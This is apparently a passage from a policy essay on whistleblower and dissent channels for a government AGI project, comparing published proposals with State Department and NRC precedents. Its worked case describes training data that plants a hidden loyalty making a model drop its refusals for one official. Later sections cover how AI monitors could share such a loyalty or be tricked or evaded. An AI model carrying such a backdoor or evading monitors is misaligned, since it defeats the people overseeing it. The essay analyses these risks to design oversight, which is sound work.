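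The most direct proposal is a single line in Forethought's 2026 policy list, which calls for whistleblower reform in national security work, "especially allowing whistleblowers to talk to Congress". The list doesn't specify whether they could go to any member or only to certain committees, or whether they would still need instructions from an intelligence director first. It suggests adding the change to one of the defense and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year, which is easier than passing a separate bill. Forethought also wants the Government Accountability Office to have more capacity to audit military and intelligence AI.

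### A project run by nine governments

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sketches a project that no single president would fully control. It would be modeled on Intelsat, which many countries set up together to run communications satellites. The United States and eight allies would found the organization and hire one or more companies to build AGI. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote it down, and he expects many of the details to be wrong.

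His safeguards would let governments restrain one another. Leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centers. Each country would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require six of the nine to agree, so any four could block it. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* also calls for rules that prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person.

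That last rule would help an engineer who found training examples favoring the American president, because she could name the provision that the examples violated. But MacAskill doesn't provide anyone for her to report them to. If she showed classified examples to a British or Japanese official without authorization, she could be prosecuted at home, even though that official's government is a part owner of the model.

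The allies might also struggle to act on what she told them. Enforcing the agreement would take two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would hold 52 percent, so the other members could not enforce it without U.S. votes. They would instead have to turn off the data centers or refuse to help decrypt the weights. Those are powerful threats, but the allies would need convincing evidence of misuse before they risked carrying them out.

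Informants would be more obviously useful under a treaty that stops countries from building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing it, perhaps for decades. Governments would gather intelligence, interview researchers and run whistleblower programs to check for banned research. A researcher could then help expose a violation by her own government. MacAskill's treaty also restricts large training runs outside the project, but he doesn't include a similar whistleblower program for people inside it.

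### The provisions compared

| Proposal | What it offers staff | Who may use it | Who receives the report | Does it cover misuse by leaders? | Whistleblower law named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024 | Nothing | Nobody | Nobody | No | None |
| *Situational Awareness* | Nothing beyond existing institutions | Nobody | Nobody | Only through courts, laws and refusals | None |
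| *America's Superintelligence Project* | Protection, a duty to report, direct contact with overseers | Mainly technical researchers | Project leaders and unspecified overseers | Only if the overseers are independent | None |
| Forethought's coup report | Secure channels and protection from retaliation | Unspecified | Unspecified "outsiders" | Yes | None |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | A dissent channel and wider legal protection | Government employees and contractors | The board, executive officials, audit and risk teams | Not specifically | Whistleblower Protection Act and the 2013 defense act |
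| Forethought's policy list | Permission to talk to Congress | Whistleblowers in national security | Congress | Yes, by implication | None |
| Forethought's draft treaty | Nothing | Nobody | Nobody | Only through other governments | None |

Only the policy list explicitly sends an employee's report to a body that doesn't answer to the president. Forethought's coup report comes close, since it proposes that legislators and courts oversee the project. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, reports would reach Congress indirectly, through inspectors general and auditors. Gladstone's overseers might be independent, but an administration could adopt all of Gladstone's reporting provisions and still employ every overseer itself.

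### Why so few plans name an outside recipient

Most of these proposals address a different problem. The commissioners and Aschenbrenner were mainly concerned about China, and Hastings-Woodhouse about losing control of the technology. It would be unfair to criticize a safety plan for not also preventing coups, but a government that adopted such a plan unchanged would have a reporting system with the same gap.

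Secrecy is another reason for caution about letting staff report misuse, because every additional recipient could leak, and an independent investigator would need the same information that Gladstone wants to keep within a small group. An author who hopes to persuade a president may also hesitate to begin with a procedure for reporting the president, though this reason appears in none of the proposals.

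The legal details are also hard to write in advance, because most of the plans don't specify which agency would run the project or who would employ the staff. But a plan can name Congress as a recipient of reports before the agency is known, as Forethought's policy list does.

### Existing law as the default

The best defense of these omissions is that existing law would apply anyway. Inspectors general would remain in place even if a proposal didn't mention them, and repeating the existing rules wouldn't give anyone a new right.

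This defense works fairly well for an ordinary contract with the Pentagon or the Energy Department. It works less well if the president places the project in an intelligence agency, where staff would have to use the 1998 procedure that stalled the complaint about Gabbard's office. It is weakest for MacAskill's project, because American contractor laws might not cover a contract with an international organization.

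Congress could also change the default when it created the project. A bill written in a hurry might exempt the project from ordinary oversight for the sake of speed or secrecy, and lawmakers working from a plan that never mentioned those protections would have no reason to notice their absence. Forethought expects officials would probably design such a project during a crisis, using whatever plans already existed. It wants somebody to prepare a plan beforehand, with outside audits, an expiry date and oversight that works for classified programs. None of the seven proposals includes draft bill language that would let an engineer bring Congress classified evidence of misuse.

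## Designing a lawful dissent channel

Anyone drafting that missing bill could borrow from federal agencies that already let staff formally object to a policy or technical decision. Those agencies did not design their channels for secret AI work or for accusing a leader of breaking the law, but their experience shows which rules people trust enough to use.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

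The State Department created its Dissent Channel during the Vietnam War, when its leaders worried about leaks and weren't getting accurate reports from the field. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul in Dhaka, let seven of his staff send a telegram urging Washington to stop the Pakistani army's violence in what is now Bangladesh. American policy didn't change. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, credit the telegram with helping to create the channel, which the department formally established a year later. Berndt is a department historian and Holzer used to oversee the channel, so they know it well but have some reason to defend it.

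A dissenting diplomat writes to the Policy Planning Staff, an office that works directly for the secretary of state. The message bypasses the author's supervisors, and the office usually replies within 60 days. The 1998 text of the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* prohibits reprisals and makes it grounds for discipline to reveal an author's name to unauthorized people. A January 2026 State Department rule exempts these messages from prepublication review. An AGI project would need the same exemption, because otherwise its reviewers might insist on reading a complaint before the recipient did.

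The State Department doesn't have to act on a dissent. A group of younger officers called the Open Forum complained about this in 1971, and it remains the channel's main weakness. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 study of six agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that replies commonly ignored the substance of the argument. Joseph Cassidy, who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, doesn't recall getting a formal reply. Much later he heard informally that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". The channel has had some successes. In 2013 David Holmes criticized the department's overlapping responsibilities for Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the department's leaders reconsidered their approach.

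Berndt and Holzer count an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017. Some former officials told POGO that people rarely use the channel because they can disagree comfortably in less formal ways. Others said they feared reprisal, with reason. In 1978 an employment board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Australia, for his messages. Purcell had been pushed into retirement, and the ambassador stayed in office for another three years. In the 1990s Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, received a formal reprimand for punishing two subordinates who had used the channel, but she kept her job.

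The channel also lets the department decide who may read a dissent. In 1975 a House committee subpoenaed a memo in which the diplomat Thomas Boyatt had criticized American policy on Cyprus. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, persuaded the committee to accept a blend of several memos instead. Boyatt says the staff cut his memo into pieces and mixed them with other text to disguise it. If an engineer's report of misuse went through a channel like this, the accused official's department could edit what Congress saw.

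### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panels

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created its Differing Professional Opinions process in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. Suppose an NRC engineer thinks the agency has underestimated the risk of flooding at a reactor. Under the agency's directive (NRC, 2023), she would normally have to discuss her concern with her managers first. If that failed, she would file a form explaining the agency's position, her objection, and what might happen if the agency ignored it. She could also suggest members for the review panel.

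At the NRC, a program manager screens the form, ideally within 10 business days, and can spend another 10 trying to settle the matter informally with the person who filed it. If that fails, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from a list the filer provides. The chair cannot be the filer's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. The filer and the panel agree on a written summary of the issues. The panel then interviews people, examines records and sends its recommendations to a senior manager, who must make a decision and explain it. NRC employees can appeal, usually to the agency's top career official, but contractors who use the process can't.

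The NRC has to resolve a dispute, whereas the State Department only has to make its leaders aware of one. Reporting a dispute to leaders takes little work and is possible on almost any subject, but they can ignore what they read. Resolving a dispute takes up experts' time and may delay other work.

The NRC's 2023 goals allowed 135 business days for a decision and 77 more for an appeal, or about ten months in total. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency now aims to decide within 11 to 21 business days. It will rank disputes by their importance to safety and free reviewers from other work until they finish. In two trials the agency averaged 7.5 business days, but both used a related process for decisions still in draft. It is not yet known whether reviewers can settle a difficult dispute over an established policy in four weeks.

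The process can change decisions. In 2019 the NRC clarified its policies after an employee appealed the rejection of his objection about reactor fuel, and a senior official commended him. However, every respondent to a 2016 survey of people who had used the process reported some negative consequence, such as being left out of meetings. That survey measured perceptions, and its pool was small because employees had been filing only about three cases a year. In a 2015 agency-wide survey, which is better evidence of the general mood, 20 percent of respondents did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

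The process does not cover allegations of misconduct, which the NRC sends to its inspector general. That office has not always been safe for dissenters. In 2012 the engineer Lawrence Criscione sent several congressional offices an unclassified report about a reactor downstream of a large dam. His superiors asked the inspector general to investigate, and the office referred Criscione for criminal prosecution, but the prosecutor declined to bring a case.

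### Hastings-Woodhouse's design

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving an AGI project a resolution mechanism modeled on the NRC's and open to both contractors and government employees. Members of the project's internal audit team could sit on the panels, and a dissenter who lost could appeal. A dissenter who wanted to remain anonymous could use a surrogate, a colleague who files the objection and relays questions and answers.

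Since a panel would be too slow for an emergency, Hastings-Woodhouse would add a version of CRITIC, the system the government uses to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could send it to its final recipients. Hastings-Woodhouse would let contractors write messages too, and suggests that the NSA could send each one to the president and the relevant project teams at the same time.

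This would work well for reporting a model that was escaping its developers' control, but badly for an engineer who suspected the NSA or the White House of misuse, because the people she suspected could block her message or read it first. Adding an inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees as recipients would partly solve this if someone other than the NSA ran the system. Congress would then receive some false alarms.

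Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. They would need only one designated person to carry out the halt. Senior staff would take turns in this role and avoid contact with the model during their turn, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The employee who called for the halt might have an hour to send a written justification to the compliance and risk monitoring teams. If the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior executive branch official would hear about it within several more hours. The board would decide when to resume training, after the technical teams had argued that it was safe. Toyota similarly lets anyone on a production line pull a cord to stop it.

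An engineer who halted a training run could interrupt an attempt to train a loyalty into a model, but her justification would go to people inside the project and then to the executive branch. If one of them had ordered the training, the engineer would have identified herself to that person within hours. Halting a training run also does nothing about a model already in use.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed changes to whistleblower law would settle whether it covers dissent channels. Existing law protects civil servants who exercise a complaint or appeal right "granted by any law, rule, or regulation", so Congress could protect civil servants who use a dissent channel by creating it in a statute, and protect contractors by naming it in the laws that cover them.

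### Who may use the channel, and for what

An AGI project could limit its channel to government employees, as the State Department does, but that would exclude most of the researchers if the project ran on contracts. Opening the channel to contractors costs money, and the NRC sometimes has to add funds to a contract to cover the time a contractor spends preparing an objection. Contractors should also be able to appeal. The Energy Department already allows this in its process for technical disputes, even though its contractors far outnumber its federal employees.

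Eligibility alone won't make people use a dissent channel. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) opened its channel to contractors in 2011. Donald Steinberg, who helped create it, remembers only one submission from his time there and regrets leaving the channel out of staff training. NASA's safety reporting system has averaged almost 25 reports a year. Staff mail their reports to an outside company, which removes identifying details before NASA's safety officials see them. The two systems differ in other ways, so anonymity may not explain all of the difference in use. An AGI project could still adopt NASA's approach, using an intermediary with security clearance.

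The channel could accept only technical objections and send reports of misconduct elsewhere, as the NRC does. Specialists could then handle each kind of complaint, but an engineer would have to know which kind hers was. A strange pattern in a model's training data could be an error or a crime. A single intake office outside the project's management would be better. It would sort reports and treat unclear cases as possible misconduct. The office would receive many ordinary policy disagreements and need enough staff to pass them on quickly. The project could still keep a separate panel for disputes that were clearly technical.

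### Recipients outside the chain of command

An inspector general's office has investigators and usually some cleared staff, but the president can dismiss the inspector general. Congressional committees don't answer to the president, but they may lack technical expertise or divide along party lines. The Government Accountability Office is a third possibility.

Using several recipients helps only if they are independent. Suppose each of three recipients has a 30 percent chance of suppressing a valid report. If they decide independently, the chance that all three suppress it is about 3 percent (0.3³). If all three take orders from the same official, that chance could stay close to 30 percent.

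The project should clear its recipients before anyone has a complaint. Congress could bar a compartment from starting work until a few named people at each recipient had been read in. Full access from the beginning would help them recognize a problem quickly, but it would also increase the number of people who could reveal everything. Alternatively, recipients could have standing permission to open a compartment's files only when a complaint arrived. This would expose less, but it would work only if no project leader had to approve the access. In either case, recipients would need a technical adviser from outside the project so that they didn't have to rely on the people under suspicion to explain the evidence.

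### Deadlines and clearances

The complaint about Gabbard's office stalled because the complainant never received instructions for contacting the intelligence committees. A project could prevent that by giving everyone those instructions on their first day. The statute could also require that a complaint go to the committees automatically if 21 days passed without a decision. Some weak complaints would then reach Congress, so the committees would need staff to filter them. Flexible deadlines would allow more careful reviews, but they would also let a leader block a complaint by not acting on it.

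Even 21 days may be too long to wait before preserving evidence, since engineers can alter a model much faster. The intake office should be able to order copies of the weights, training data and logs within 24 hours, before anyone decides whether the complaint is valid. Each copy of the weights would need the same security as the original.

Protecting whistleblowers' clearances involves a harder compromise. If filing a complaint prevented the agency from suspending or revoking a clearance, a spy who expected to be caught could file one and keep working. But under its ordinary powers, the agency could remove a whistleblower long before her appeal ended. It would be better to let the agency suspend her access to the project while she kept her pay and a limited clearance to discuss the complaint with its recipients and her lawyer. An honest employee might still be kept from work she cared about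 for months.

A ban on retaliation also needs someone willing to enforce it. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say* cites a government audit that found the Energy Department had punished contractors for retaliation only three times in 20 years, once with just a stern letter. Congress could let the inspector general withhold part of a contractor's fee. Contractors would probably respond by asking for more money or by documenting every criticism of an employee more carefully.

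### Appeals and a duty to report

An NRC employee's appeal stays within the agency. That is tolerable for disputes about reactor fuel, but an AGI project's staff would need an appeal outside the executive branch for complaints about its leaders. Congress could assign these appeals to a court that already hears secret evidence, such as the one that approves intelligence wiretaps. The executive branch would probably object that judges were interfering with its control of national security information. Congress could reduce that conflict by letting the court decide only whether the project had followed the dissent procedure. A judge could order officials to deliver an overdue complaint or preserve a model without deciding whether the accusation was true. The recipients would hear the engineer's complaint but might still reject it.

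If reporting remained voluntary, frightened employees could stay silent. A general duty to report anything suspicious would give them a reason to speak, but it would also produce many defensive reports and let managers punish critics for whatever they had failed to mention. Congress could limit the duty to a short list of warning signs, such as a training instruction that favored a named person or an order to switch off a usage log, though clever wrongdoers would avoid the listed signs. The duty should apply only if staff could fulfill it by reporting to an independent recipient.

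### If every recipient fails

An inspector general might drop a valid report, the committees might ignore it, and the court might find that everyone had followed the rules. The simplest response is to offer no further channel. This protects secrets best, but the engineer must then either stay silent or commit a crime by disclosing them.

Congress could give a dissenter a last lawful step, such as a meeting with the leaders of both parties in each chamber. It could also require a public count of overdue or unresolved complaints. This count would reveal little about the technology, although a rival could infer from a sudden increase that the project was in trouble.

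A more radical option is a public interest defense, which would let a court acquit someone who had first reported to every official recipient and then disclosed as little as possible. Canada's secrecy law already has a limited version. A public interest defense would make officials more reluctant to ignore a report, but a mistaken employee could do damage that a trial couldn't undo.

Staff could also have a right to stop working on something they reasonably believed was illegal, and to move to another job without penalty. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a rule protecting workers who refuse tasks that they reasonably fear could kill or seriously injure them. An AGI project would need a new rule, since misuse usually endangers people other than its staff. Refusing would let an engineer avoid acting against her conscience, but her managers could still give the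 work to someone else.

### One case under both systems

Suppose an AI company trains a model for the NSA. An engineer there checks a batch of 40,000 training examples and finds 300 that reward the model for dropping its usual refusals when one senior official makes the request. She isn't allowed to read the specification, so she can't tell whether anyone approved this. Only five people have handled the batch.

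| Route | Where it stalls under present law | What the improved design changes | Where it could still stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking her manager | The question may reach whoever ordered the training | She can go straight to the outside intake office | Her manager may already suspect her |
| Inspector general | The office may depend on the project's own experts | It has its own adviser and immediate access to the compartment | The president can dismiss the inspector general |
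| Intelligence committees | She may wait indefinitely for instructions | She already has them, and the complaint arrives by day 21 | The majority party may not want to investigate |
| Stopping the training | She has no authority to do it | She can halt it briefly while the office copies the evidence | Leaders may resume it, and models already in use keep running |
| Keeping her clearance | The agency can suspend it for up to a year before she can appeal | She keeps her pay and can still talk to the recipients | She may never return to the project |

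Under current law, her best option would probably be to take the 300 examples to an inspector general. Her complaint could stall with the director of national intelligence whether or not the inspector general's office found it credible. If the company fired her, she would have to rely on remedies controlled by the executive branch.

Under the improved design, she files on Monday through a surrogate. By Tuesday the intake office has copied the training data of six teams, so that its request doesn't narrow the source to the five people who handled her batch. An immediate halt would warn the suspect, and the model won't be in use for another month, so the office decides against one. Over the next week, a reviewer compares the examples with the specification and checks who added them.

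If the specification doesn't mention the official, the reviewer has good evidence that someone bypassed the approved process, and can investigate that person. The case is harder if the specification openly requires the model to defer to the official, because that policy might be legal. The committees would at least learn about the policy, but they would have to decide whether to change the law or cut off funding.

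The design might also fail if no readable training example revealed the loyalty, which could happen if someone had planted it in an earlier model that helped train this one. The engineer would then have nothing to report, however good the channel was.

### AI systems as reporters

An AI system might detect misuse that no employee sees. Forethought proposes automatic reports to outside overseers, which could come from the model doing the work or from a separate monitor that reads its logs. A monitor could also check the model's written reasoning because, as Forethought points out, AI systems "think out loud".

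The number of alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose the project's model handles a million requests a day, of which 10 are abusive. A monitor catches nine of these and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. Overseers would get about 1,000 false alarms a day and nine real ones. They could manage this by grouping the alarms by account. If the project had 10,000 users and the false alarms were spread evenly, the average user would cause one about every 10 days, so an account with nine in one day would stand out. A careful abuser could avoid detection this way by spreading requests across many accounts.

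An AI system with permission to contact outsiders would also be a tempting target for spies, who might fake evidence of a crime to trick it into sending secrets to the wrong person. To limit this risk, each alarm could contain only a reference number, which a cleared reviewer would use to find the matching entry in the project's logs.

The greatest danger is that the monitor has the same hidden loyalty as the model it is checking. A different developer could supply the monitor, and the project's leaders could be barred from retraining it, though that developer would then have to know some of the project's secrets. Overseers could also submit fake abusive requests to check that the monitor's alarms still reached them. The State Department tests its CRITIC system similarly, through exercises in which staff try to deliver a simulated message in less than ten minutes. Such tests would catch a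 monitor that someone had switched off, but might miss one trained to ignore abusive requests from a single official.

### Spies, leaks and presidents

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could fake safety concerns to stop training. Requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour would limit the damage. If someone halted training for an hour every day, the project would lose about 4 percent of its time, plus the time needed to restart, and that person would soon attract attention. The project could instead let staff only request a halt, which would prevent most sabotage of this kind but might be too slow in a real emergency.

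A spy might also file false complaints to learn what other teams were doing. The intake office could prevent this by telling complainants whether it had upheld their complaints but nothing about compartments they had not joined.

Adding recipients increases the risk of leaks, though the increase can be small. If each of a project's 2,000 staff had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking something in a given year, there would be an average of two leaks a year. Eight recipients who were each ten times as likely to leak would add only 0.08. But a recipient who can open every compartment could do far more harm than a typical employee, and foreign intelligence services would know whom to target. These risks are a good reason to have few recipients and check what they open, but not to do without them, since employees who have no lawful way to raise concerns may be more tempted to leak.

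The hardest objection to answer is that a president could ignore the channel or abolish it. A channel created by an agency's internal rules is especially vulnerable. In early 2025 hundreds of officials signed a Dissent Channel message opposing the dismantling of USAID, as reported in The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits the message with prompting congressional inquiries, but the administration dismantled the agency anyway, and USAID's own dissent channel ended with it.

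An administration can also leave a channel in place but make people afraid to use it. *At the Breaking Point* (2025), a report by the diplomats' union AFSA, describes several such changes. The administration ended collective bargaining for much of the Foreign Service and added a rating of employees' "fidelity" to their evaluations. In the union's survey of more than 2,100 members, 77 percent called the rating a major or moderate concern. The union opposed these changes and surveyed only its own members, so the figure may not represent all diplomats. Still, diplomats have an obvious reason to avoid formal dissent if their bosses rate their fidelity.

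Even offices that Congress created can lose their leaders. POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* recounts that President Trump fired Hampton Dellinger, the head of the Office of Special Counsel, in February 2025. An AGI project's dissent channel could be harder to disable if Congress established it by statute and tied the project's funding to it. For example, the law could cut off funding for new training runs if the intake office had no leader for 60 days. That would give the president a reason to fill the post, although appointing a loyalist would also satisfy the rule.

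Forethought's 2025 coup report offers another reply. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that some are beyond one person's control and that others are harder to remove if they work efficiently and people understand why they exist. Leaders might also consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, which a safeguard could prevent. This is plausible for an official tempted by weak oversight, but less reassuring about a president who already intends to break the law and whose party controls Congress. The statute should therefore require every complaint to go to both parties' committee staff. The minority party usually can't issue a subpoena by itself, but its members could ask questions that the majority would prefer to avoid.
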